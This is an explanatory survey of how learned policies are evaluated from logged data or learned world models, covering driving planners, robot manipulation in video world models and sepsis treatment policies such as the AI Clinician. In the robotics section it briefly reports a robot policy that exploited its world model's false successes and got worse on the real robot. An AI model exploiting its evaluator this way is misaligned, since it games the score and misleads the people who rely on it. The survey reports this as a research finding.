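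$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w_i\, s_2^i, \qquad \hat w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s_1$ is the first plan's score and the weights add up to 1. Like importance weights, they shift the average towards situations that the target policy would produce. With the default $\sigma^2$ of 0.1 square metres, a position 0.1 metres from the endpoint gets about twice the weight of one 0.4 metres away. But the available positions are 5 metres apart along the road, so the nearest one can still be a poor match.

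Cao and colleagues tested this on 83 planners by comparing their scores with their results on eight-second drives in another simulator, nuPlan. The two-stage score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with those results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, while the average distance from the human's path showed almost no correlation. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because they chose the weighting and the way of combining the stages after comparing correlations on these planners.

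These planners also received exact positions and maps instead of camera images, so the correlation doesn't show whether artificial images distort the results. In a separate check, a camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial versions of the same views, which suggests that the distortion is small.

One-stage and two-stage scoring both remain in use. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) applies the newer formula in one stage to NAVSIM's original test scenes and in two stages to a harder set. Cao and colleagues discourage the one-stage use, and readers need to check whether a published "NAVSIM v2" score is one-stage or two-stage.

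Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight driving systems that had both an original NAVSIM score and a result on Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90. For the older measure, distance from the recorded path, the rank correlation with Bench2Drive results was −0.36 across seven systems. A negative correlation is expected because larger errors should go with worse driving, but one this weak across so few systems could easily be due to chance.

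SafeDrive, a cautious system, had the largest difference in rank, placing third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues point out that driving slightly slowly barely lowers the score over four seconds, but over a whole route it can lead to missed green lights, penalties for slowness and a timeout. Replayed traffic also hides the effect of cutting in on another driver, who in reality might brake or swerve. The system with the best NAVSIM score finished 6 points behind the best system on Bench2Drive, where repeated runs of the same system can differ by about 5 points.

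A team at Waymo, the self-driving car company, found that open-loop error, which measures how far a model departs from the recorded driving it is meant to copy, predicts closed-loop failures among models of one design as data and computing power grow. The relationship doesn't hold across designs. Open-loop error may therefore help developers decide whether to add training data, even if they can't use it to choose between different kinds of model.

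None of these results comes from full-size cars on public roads, and Cao and colleagues say they do not claim that their score predicts real driving. The closest to a road test is a small experiment in which Aich and colleagues drove a radio-controlled car along a route with five turns and three pedestrian crossings. Their uncertainty-weighted error improved on the older measures by more than it had in CARLA.

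## Robot manipulation: testing policies inside learned world models

In 2019 Irpan and colleagues avoided predicting camera images because nobody could yet do it reliably. Video generators are now good enough to make this practical. Researchers train one on recorded robot data to predict what the cameras will show after a given movement, then run a policy inside the generated video and count how often it succeeds. This is a direct method, with the video generator as its world model. Unlike SIMPLER, it doesn't require building a simulated copy of each scene.

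### One rollout, step by step

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025) is the most varied test so far of whether robot policies can be evaluated inside a learned world model.

1. Four cameras on a real robot record the starting scene. The policy receives these images and a written instruction.
2. The policy outputs one second of arm movements.
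3. The world model takes the current images and the arm positions that those movements command, and generates the video that should follow.
4. The policy receives the latest generated images and chooses its next movements. The loop continues until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

In symbols, let $\hat o_t$ be the generated images at step $t$, $\ell$ the instruction and $\hat p$ the world model. The loop alternates between

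$$\hat a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,\hat o_t,\ell) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat o_{t+1} \sim \hat p(\cdot\,|\,\hat o_{0:t},\hat a_t),$$

and the estimated success rate is the share of videos that the judge marks as successes.

Errors can enter at every stage of the evaluation. The starting images don't show how heavy or slippery an object is. A real arm may not reach the commanded position if something blocks it. The generated video may get the moment of contact wrong, and errors can accumulate because later images build on earlier ones. The judge may also misread the video.

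Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to one side of a banana. A real arm would rise empty, and the policy would see the banana still on the table and perhaps try again. But if the generated video shows the banana rising with the gripper, the policy carries it to the bowl and the rollout counts as a success. The policy can't correct the mistake because it sees only generated images.

### Google DeepMind's Veo study

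The team built the world model by further training Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The policies were eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements for a two-armed robot. The team tested them on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in another language. The whole study, including the altered scenes described below, used more than 1,600 real trials.

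In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low. A developer could therefore use the predictions to choose between versions, but not to judge whether the chosen version was reliable enough to deploy. Choosing between versions with similar success rates would still be uncertain, because a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points after 80 real trials.

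The team then made four kinds of change to the scenes that were not in the policies' training data: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. An image-editing model altered the overhead view, and another version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. Afterwards, the team rebuilt these scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them. Because the scenes were generated before they were built, this part is closer to a forecast than most backtests are.

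For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would lower its success rate the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a linear correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, though the predictions were again too low. Because there were so few kinds of change to compare, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from below zero to almost 1. The world model also compared the five policies well when the change was a cloth or a toy. It compared them less well with unfamiliar objects, because every policy did badly.

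The videos can also show why a policy fails. When the instruction named a pink brush, which the policy had never handled, the arm in the generated video went to a familiar banana instead. Many predicted failures with unfamiliar objects were like this, and a developer could respond by collecting more varied training data.

The most distinctive use is searching for unsafe behaviour, because doing so on a real robot can injure someone. The team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept only those in which judging the danger required both the image and the request. In one video, the policy was asked to quickly grab a red block, and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with props and a real robot, which behaved in the same unsafe ways. These are selected examples,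 so they show that the method can find real hazards but not how many it misses.

Eight seconds is short for a household task, and contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate. In one generated video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

### Who chose the actions?

In the Veo study, the policy chose its actions after seeing generated images. Some other studies instead give the world model the actions the robot took in the real trial. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world model called HF-WM, which receives the first image of a real trial and the policy's full sequence of actions. GPT-5 then judges the resulting video. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also replays recorded actions, but uses people as judges.

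A test shows whether a world model can predict results before deployment only if the policy chooses the actions during the test. Replaying recorded actions requires someone to have already run the policy on the robot, so the real outcome is already known. The recorded actions also contain clues to that outcome. For example, the first grasp probably failed if the arm goes back to the same spot and closes the gripper again, and probably succeeded if the arm moves to the bowl and opens the gripper.

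WEAVER may receive an even stronger clue. In the replays, Jain and colleagues used the joint positions the robot had actually reached, instead of estimating them from the policy's commands. The format of their data suggests that these records include the measured width of the gripper. If so, they would nearly show whether the robot was holding something, because a gripper that has closed on a cup stays wider than one that has closed on nothing.

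Replaying a trial's recorded actions is still a useful check of the predicted physics. A world model that can't reproduce the trial from those actions is unlikely to do better when it must also generate the images the policy acts on.

Three other studies let the policy choose its actions. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that predicts the robot's joint positions as well as its camera images, since many policies use both. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains its world model on recordings of a robot handling objects without supervision. *Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions of what touch sensors on the gripper would record. The table shows how well each world model's predicted success rates correlated with the real ones.

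| World model | Actions | Policies and tasks | Real trials | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | Recorded | 6 policies, same 90 test sessions | 540 | 0.98 |
| WEAVER, after fine-tuning | Recorded | 2 policies, 5 tasks | 20 per task | 0.86 |
| ProWorld | Chosen by policy | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 200 | 0.95 |
| Ctrl-World, in ProWorld's test | Chosen by policy | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 200 | 0.33 |
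| PlayWorld | Chosen by policy | 18 policies | 360 | 0.88 |
| Physical Canvas, before and after outcome training | Chosen by policy | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 720 | 0.60 and 0.89 (average of four tasks) |

HF-WM has the highest correlation, and its predicted success rates were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. A forecast could not normally be this accurate, because for a policy that succeeds half the time, luck alone would shift the success rate over 90 independent trials by about 4 points on average. A replay can do better because it follows the same trials it is scored against. The error is also calculated from totals, so a failure that GPT-5 marks as a success can cancel out a success it marks as a failure.

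WEAVER's result depended on fine-tuning with 250 real rollouts, 50 for each task, collected with one of the two policies under test. Before fine-tuning, its correlation was 0.56, close to the 0.55 for Ctrl-World, an earlier world model. Fine-tuning raised the linear correlation to 0.86 and the rank correlation to 0.87, but the root mean squared error was still 19 percentage points.

ProWorld's 0.95 is the strongest result among those in which the policy chose the actions. With 12 combinations of policy and task, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld and −0.30 to 0.76 for Ctrl-World. The intervals don't overlap, but they are calculated as if the 12 combinations were independent, which they are not. Some of the difference may come from Wang and colleagues adapting ProWorld to the test robot and its tasks, which they don't mention doing for Ctrl-World.

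A correlation across different tasks can also be high even when the estimator can't compare policies. If every policy succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another, an estimator that predicts only which task is harder will get a high correlation. Xing and colleagues avoid this by calculating a correlation for each task and averaging the four. Each correlation covers nine batches of 20 trials, but the batches come from only three policies, so most of them repeat a comparison instead of adding a new one.

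PlayWorld has the broadest comparison, with 18 policies. Yin and colleagues varied the amount and quality of the policies' training data, which produced a wide range of success rates and made a high correlation easier to reach. But they ran only 20 real trials per policy, so the measured real-world success rates are noisy. If the true rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, even perfect estimates would correlate with the measured rates at only about 0.93.

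### Imagined success and imagined failure

Yin and colleagues found that the most common error in world models trained on human-collected data was "hallucinated success", where the generated video shows a task succeeding although the real attempt failed. The likely cause is that people usually record demonstrations to teach a robot a task, so the training data contain many grasps that work and few that miss. A model trained on them learns to predict that an object will rise after a gripper closes near it.

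World models can also underestimate how often a policy succeeds. An object can blur, change shape or disappear during a long video, causing a policy to fail in the video when it would have succeeded in reality. World models that Jain and colleagues had not fine-tuned usually underestimated success, especially when the robot had to pour coffee beans, which move in complicated ways and rarely appear in the training data.

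A simple calculation shows how the two errors combine. Let $p$ be a policy's real success rate, $h$ the share of real failures that the evaluation counts as successes, and $m$ the share of real successes that it counts as failures. The predicted success rate is then

$$\hat p = (1-m)\,p + h\,(1-p) = h + (1-m-h)\,p.$$

If $h$ and $m$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the predicted success rate rises linearly with the real one, so the correlation is perfect even though nearly all the predictions are wrong. The predictions are too high for policies whose real success rate is below $h/(h+m)$ and too low for those above it.

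Wang and colleagues report such a line for ProWorld before they added failed attempts to its training data: $\hat p = 0.18 + 0.76\,p$. Under the formula, this line implies that about 18% of real failures appeared as successes and about 6% of real successes as failures. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get an estimate of 26%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would get 86%. These error rates are approximate, because each real success rate came from about 17 trials, and noise in those rates also flattens a fitted line.

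The ranking goes wrong when the world model's errors differ between policies. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time. The first fails by narrowly missing the object, and the second by reaching for the wrong one. If the world model shows 40% of the narrow misses as successes but all of the wrong choices as failures, the first policy appears to succeed 70% of the time and the second 50%.

Training can make this worse, because a policy trained inside a world model can learn to exploit the model's errors. Yin and colleagues tried to improve a policy by trial and error inside a world model trained on demonstrations. The policy began to exploit failures that the model showed as successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. A high score from the same world model would then be poor evidence that the policy had improved.

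### What training on failures changed

Wang and colleagues produced failed grasps in a physics simulator by replaying successful movements with the arm shifted to one side and keeping the attempts in which the object barely left the table. These made up 10% of the data in the last stage of adaptation. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the fitted line changed to $\hat p = 0.11 + 0.82\,p$. The main benefit was that weak policies were overestimated less. A policy with a real success rate of 10% would get an estimate of 19% instead of 26%. At 90%, the estimate would fall from 87% to 84%, which is further from the truth.

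Yin and colleagues collected examples of failure by letting a robot play. One model proposed tasks from the camera image and a policy attempted them, and the system could run for up to eight hours without anyone present. To compare types of training data, they had the world model replay recorded actions and measured how much the generated clips differed visually from the real ones. Training on six hours of robot play instead of six hours of human demonstrations reduced this difference by about 18% for missed grasps but only 2% for successful attempts. Data from people handling the objects freely gave the worst policy estimates of the three, even though it was more varied than demonstrations. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data may not help if the behavior in it doesn't resemble what policies do.

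Physical Canvas learns from task outcomes more directly. Xing and colleagues trained a classifier on real images to recognise a completed task, then penalised the world model when the classifier gave different results for a generated image and the matching real one. The penalty applied to missed successes as well as false ones. It raised the average correlation within tasks from 0.60 to 0.89. The correlation rose most for placing test tubes and moving blocks, and barely rose for turning a Rubik's Cube, where it was already high.

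Tu and colleagues trained HF-WM on failures without any videos of them. They took successful recordings, altered the actions, for example by opening the gripper partway through a lift, and had the world model generate several videos of what might happen. They then rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. Before this training, a cup in the model's videos could stay in the air after the gripper let go.

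To check the effect, Tu and colleagues estimated the robot's actions from each generated video and compared them with the actions given to the world model. For failed attempts, the mismatch fell from 0.376 to 0.336, close to the 0.328 for successful attempts. The same reward training without altered actions left the mismatch on failed attempts at 0.374, so the altered actions seem to have mattered. But they don't report the policy comparison both with and without this training, so it's unclear how much the training contributed to the correlation of 0.98.

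### Realistic video is not enough

A world model that generates attractive video can still evaluate policies poorly. When Xing and colleagues added the penalty for wrong outcomes, the policy estimates became much more accurate, while some measures of image quality improved and others got worse. A blurred table does little harm to the estimates if the model correctly predicts where the object ends up.

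Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *GigaWorld-1*, a much larger comparison of seven video world models and four ways of representing actions. They also collected generated videos from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Following the policy's actions consistently over a long rollout mattered more than producing realistic images over a short one. Training on general video helped, but only if the world model stayed responsive to the robot's actions after specialising. The representation of actions, the model's memory of earlier images and the final stage of training also had a strong effect.

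Ma and colleagues report more than 324,000 generated rollouts, but each is only a short segment. A complete attempt contains 20 to 30 segments, so the total equals roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. Chaining so many segments together also helps explain why consistency mattered so much.

People scored the complete attempts from 0 to 3. A correct outcome earned 3 with realistic video and 2 without, and a wrong outcome earned 1 with realistic video and 0 without. Averaging these scores can hide how often the world model predicts the right outcome, which matters most. A model that always predicts the right outcome in unrealistic video averages 2, and so does one that produces realistic video but gets half the outcomes wrong. Anyone choosing an evaluator therefore needs to see the share of correct outcomes separately.

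### What a correlation over six policies can show

In replays of six policies, HF-WM's results agreed very closely with the real ones. The correlation was 0.983, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.998, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The world model also ranked the policies correctly, except that it tied two whose real results differed by a single success.

Estimates can correlate this highly with real success rates and still rank the policies wrongly. Suppose five policies have real success rates of 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, and their estimates are 51%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 49%. The correlation is zero, so the estimates are useless for ranking these five. If a sixth policy has a real rate and an estimate of 10%, the correlation across all six rises to 0.99, because both numbers are far lower for that policy than for the others. HF-WM's rank correlation of 0.96 makes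 it unlikely that an outlier like this explains its result, but for other results readers need the individual success rates, or at least a rank correlation, to rule that out.

Six policies are also too few to show how often the world model would be wrong about a new one. Before deployment, a developer would particularly want to catch unusual types of failure that the evaluator misses. If one policy in ten had such a failure, a random sample of six would include no such policy about half the time.

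Comparisons between policies with similar success rates are even harder to check. If trials are independent, a team would need about 1,560 real trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55%. That is nearly as many trials per policy as the entire Veo study used. The published results therefore provide little evidence about whether world models can detect the small improvements that often separate one version of a policy from the next.

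## Sepsis treatment: estimates that could not be checked against patients

Researchers can usually test a policy for a recommender or robot by running it. In intensive care, they often have only the off-policy estimate, because an untested treatment policy could kill patients. The best-known case is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

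### The records and the estimate

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as blood pressure, age and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped these descriptions into 750 patient states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions per step. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

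The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward. They repeated this 500 times with different clusterings. For each version they calculated a self-normalised importance-weighted estimate on held-out patients, then kept the version with the highest 95% lower confidence bound.

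They evaluated that version on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. The learned policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

These values are easier to judge as death rates. If a share $m$ of patients dies, the average reward is $100(1-2m)$, so a value of 84.5 means a mortality of about 8%. The AI Clinician discounts later rewards slightly, so the implied mortality is even lower. Actual hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%. If the estimate were right, different doses of two standard treatments would have prevented at least half of the deaths. Such a large gain is a reason to suspect the estimate, since Komorowski and colleagues observed that 10 to 15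 years of attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

A few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had described how such estimates can go wrong. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, trained a similar policy on the same Boston database, again with 750 states and 25 actions. Their results are for that policy, not the published AI Clinician.

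Like the grasping policies, this one is deterministic, so a patient's record counts only if the doctors gave the recommended doses at every step. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients qualified, and the effective sample size cannot exceed that number. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. If doctors chose the recommended doses 60% of the time, independently at each step, about 13% of four-step stays would match throughout, but only about 0.13% of 13-step stays would. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

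The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by treating the policy as if it took its recommended action 99% of the time and split the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. Every patient then has some weight, but a single mismatch with the recommended action makes the patient's treatment about 2,400 times less likely under the policy. A few patients whose treatment closely matched the recommendations will therefore usually still supply most of the total weight.

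Gottesman and colleagues also found that the result depended on the estimator. Unnormalised weighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A direct method estimated the policy's value at about 70, although with the discounting in that study even zero mortality would normally give a value of only about 50. A self-normalised doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors, but it had some of the direct method's upward bias. With self-normalised weighting alone, the learned policy no longer had an advantage, and a policy of never treating anyone had the highest estimated value.

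The recommendations were unstable too. When the group divided patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

Komorowski and colleagues also offered as evidence that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave any. Both graphs had the same U shape, with the fewest deaths where the doses matched. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so large gaps between actual and recommended doses occur mostly in patients who were already likely to die.

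### How withholding treatment can look best

The AI Clinician's own results contained a similar warning. In most of its 500 versions, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, as Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a log contains 1,000 patients, 800 mild cases and 200 severe ones. Of the mild cases, 5% die. Doctors give vasopressors to all the severe cases, 40% of whom die, but 70% would die without the drugs. Overall mortality is therefore 12%. The target policy treats mild cases as the doctors do but never gives vasopressors to severe ones, so its true mortality is 18%.

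1. The policy agrees with the doctors about the 800 mild cases. Each has a weight of 1, and together they contribute 40 deaths.
2. The policy would never have treated the 200 severe cases as the doctors did. Each has a weight of 0, so their 80 deaths drop out.
3. The log has no untreated severe cases to take their place, so nothing represents the 140 deaths that the policy would cause.
4. The self-normalised estimate divides the 40 remaining deaths by the remaining weight of 800, which gives a mortality of 5%.

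The policy that would cause the most deaths appears to save more than half of the patients who died. An analyst could notice that the average weight is 0.8 instead of 1, but a few patients whose treatment matched the policy are enough to hide the problem. If doctors had left two of the 200 severe cases untreated, at random, those two records would each have a weight of 100, and the average weight would be exactly 1. The estimated mortality would then be 4% if both patients survived, 14% if one did and 24% if neither did. The expected estimate is the correct 18%, but there is a 9% chance that both patients survive and the estimate is 4%.

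A learning algorithm makes such luck more likely because it searches for the policy that looks best. If it considers 20 equally bad policies whose estimates each depend on a different pair of patients, there is an 85% chance that at least one will appear to have a mortality of 4%. Gottesman and colleagues saw this effect in their own learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients because the log contained many deaths under aggressive treatment and almost no data on minimal treatment.

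### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of such a policy to see how it behaves, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Mortality in this group was 40%, and the best learned policy's estimated value implied mortality of about 30%. Yet for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours, the policy recommended no treatment. They argued that when a policy acts differently from the doctors in difficult cases, importance weighting gives those cases almost no weight, so they barely lower the policy's estimated value.

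Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug estimate was misleading, because it counts only the healthiest patients. But they denied that their policy benefited from the same effect, since it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a much smaller group of patients and a single hand-picked case.

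Those objections to the re-implementation are fair, and one patient can't show that a policy is bad on average. The defence of the original estimate is weaker, because even a policy that doesn't recommend "no drugs" benefits from selective matching if the patients whose treatment happened to match were healthier than the rest in ways the weights did not correct.

The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time, so most recommendations were not very unusual. But if doctors choose the recommended action only 5% of the time at each step, they will hardly ever follow the recommendations for a whole stay. Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and their model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual figure of 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the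 results of what doctors did, but it could still be wrong about treatments they rarely tried.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed with their critics that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to direct treatment and needed prospective testing.

### What doctors see and the record omits

A larger log could in principle reduce the problems described so far, but not hidden confounding, which occurs when doctors act on relevant information missing from the record.

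Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look gravely ill at the bedside. Vasopressors reduce the risk of death by a fifth in both groups, from 50% to 40% for those who look gravely ill and from 10% to 8% for the others. Doctors give them to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, looked gravely ill | 400 | 160 | 40% |
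| Treated, did not | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| **All treated** | **500** | **168** | **33.6%** |
| Untreated, looked gravely ill | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Untreated, did not | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| **All untreated** | **500** | **90** | **18%** |

Mortality would be 24% if everyone were treated and 30% if nobody were. An analyst who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that treatment nearly doubles the risk of death.

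The usual diagnostics don't reveal the error. According to the record, every patient had a 50% chance of treatment, so for the policy of treating nobody, each untreated patient has a weight of 2. The average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 500. With 100 times as many patients, the estimate's standard error would fall from 1.7 percentage points to 0.17, but the estimate would still be 18%.

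In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found that their learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave them only about 40% of the time and less often in the last ten hours. Some families had decided, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures. The data did not include those decisions, so end-of-life care would look like undertreatment in the records.

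Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude such patients from the AI Clinician's data. They removed patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the recorded period ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This probably excluded many patients whose treatment was withdrawn, but they had to infer the decision from the drug record, so the rule would miss, for example, a patient whose family declined vasopressors from the start.

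### From an assumed bias to a range of values

Since the log can't show how strong the hidden confounding is, an analyst can assume a maximum strength and calculate every estimate consistent with it. This is called sensitivity analysis. In one common version, $e$ is the probability of treatment according to the record, $e^*$ is the true probability given everything the doctor knew, and a number $\Lambda \ge 1$ limits how far their odds can differ:

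$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

Setting $\Lambda = 1$ assumes no hidden confounding. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, a patient whose chance of treatment is estimated from the record at 50% may have had a true chance between 40% and 60%.

In the example, the correct weight for each patient then lies between $1 + 1/\Lambda$ and $1 + \Lambda$, instead of being exactly 2. The highest possible mortality results from giving every death the largest weight and every survivor the smallest, so that a death counts $\Lambda$ times as much. The lowest results from doing the opposite. If the observed mortality in a group is $m$, the limits are

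$$\frac{m}{m + \Lambda(1-m)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Lambda m}{\Lambda m + (1-m)}.$$

| Assumed $\Lambda$ | True chance of treatment | Mortality if nobody is treated | Mortality if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 40–60% | 13–25% | 25–43% |
| 2 | 33–67% | 10–31% | 20–50% |
| 4 | 20–80% | 5–47% | 11–67% |

Withholding treatment looks better only when $\Lambda$ is below about 1.5. Above that, the ranges overlap and we can no longer tell from the log which policy is safer. In this example the doctors' real probabilities were 20% and 80%, so the correct $\Lambda$ is 4.

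Choosing $\Lambda$ takes medical judgement. One approach is to leave a recorded variable, such as a blood test, out of the calculation and see how much the treatment probabilities change. Clinicians can then judge whether the information missing from the records is likely to matter more or less than that test did.

The method is much less informative for long sequences of decisions. Suppose a stay has 14 steps, each with a recorded treatment probability of 50% and a $\Lambda$ of 1.5. In the worst case the distortions multiply, and the correct weight for a death could be $1.5^{14}$, or about 290, times the weight for a survival. An estimated mortality of 18% would then be compatible with a true mortality anywhere from under 0.1% to about 98%. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that hidden information affected only one or two decisions, but would need a medical reason for that assumption.

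### Recommending only where doctors differ

A policy that rarely departs from normal practice is easier to evaluate. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), using 15,653 intensive-care stays from the Boston database. They looked for groups of similar patients whose doctors had chosen differently among four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. This reduced 102,844 recorded time points to 19 "decision regions". The policy makes its own recommendations only in those regions and follows common practice elsewhere.

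Most steps therefore leave a patient's weight unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards. The policies had effective sample sizes of 705, 771 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Their estimated scores ranged from −0.48 to −0.30, all better than the −0.67 for current practice.

With only 19 regions, clinicians could also inspect every recommendation. They found some sensible, such as leaving borderline low blood pressure untreated when other measurements were normal. In two other regions, the policies advised giving fluids and vasopressors to patients who had already received high doses, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to investigate similar cases further. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been beyond help, but hidden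 confounding could lead to the same recommendation. If doctors treated the patients who looked worst, treatment would be associated with worse outcomes even if it helped.

A large effective sample size does not rule out confounding by information missing from the record. Doctors may treat two patients with similar records differently because the doctors have different habits, which is ideal for OPE, or because they noticed something the record omits. Searching for such disagreements turns up both kinds of case without distinguishing between them.

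### Confidence bounds and clinical review

Another safeguard is to accept a policy only if the lower confidence bound on its value exceeds the value of current practice. The AI Clinician passed a test of this kind. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy for giving steroids in sepsis that also passed. This policy withheld steroids on 62% of patient-days in the test data, compared with 52% for doctors. The researchers had expected a bias toward withholding them, because doctors tend to give steroids to sicker patients.

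A confidence bound allows for sampling error but not for that bias. In the example of the 1,000 identical records, the policy of treating nobody has an estimated mortality of 18%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 21%. That limit is below the 25.8% mortality in the log, so the policy passes the test even though its true mortality is 30%.

Clinical reviewers may catch errors that statistics miss, but they judge recommendations against what doctors already believe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study that used simulated patients, notes that a system meant to improve on current care must sometimes recommend something doctors would not have done, and that doctors must then decide whether the advice is better or harmful. Reviewers are therefore most useful for rejecting obviously dangerous advice, and they cannot confirm that unfamiliar advice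 would save lives.

### Where these policies stand in 2026

No published trial appears to have tested whether following the AI Clinician improves survival, so its estimated value of 84.5 has not been confirmed or refuted in patients.

Imperial College London, where several of the AI Clinician's creators work, planned two prospective studies. In the first, off-duty doctors reviewed the system's recommendations for current patients without using them in treatment. DecenTrialz's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* lists an estimated 15 patients and a planned end in August 2024. The second would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, it was meant to test feasibility with 64 participants before a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. A copy of the registration,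 *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a planned completion date of June 2023 and an unknown status. Neither study could have tested the original estimate, because neither compared the survival of patients treated with and without the system's advice.

Using the AI Clinician in emergency departments would create further problems. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes an assessment of this use in which fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

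Researchers continue to train new policies on old records. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, kept their policy close to settings that doctors were likely to choose, estimated that it would reduce mortality, and called for prospective trials. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) introduces a new learning method but still assesses its sepsis policy on the Boston data, because the researchers do not test on live patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes clinical use as still far from reality and identifies evaluation as the main obstacle. One problem it raises is that a policy can score well by imitating things doctors did for non-therapeutic reasons.

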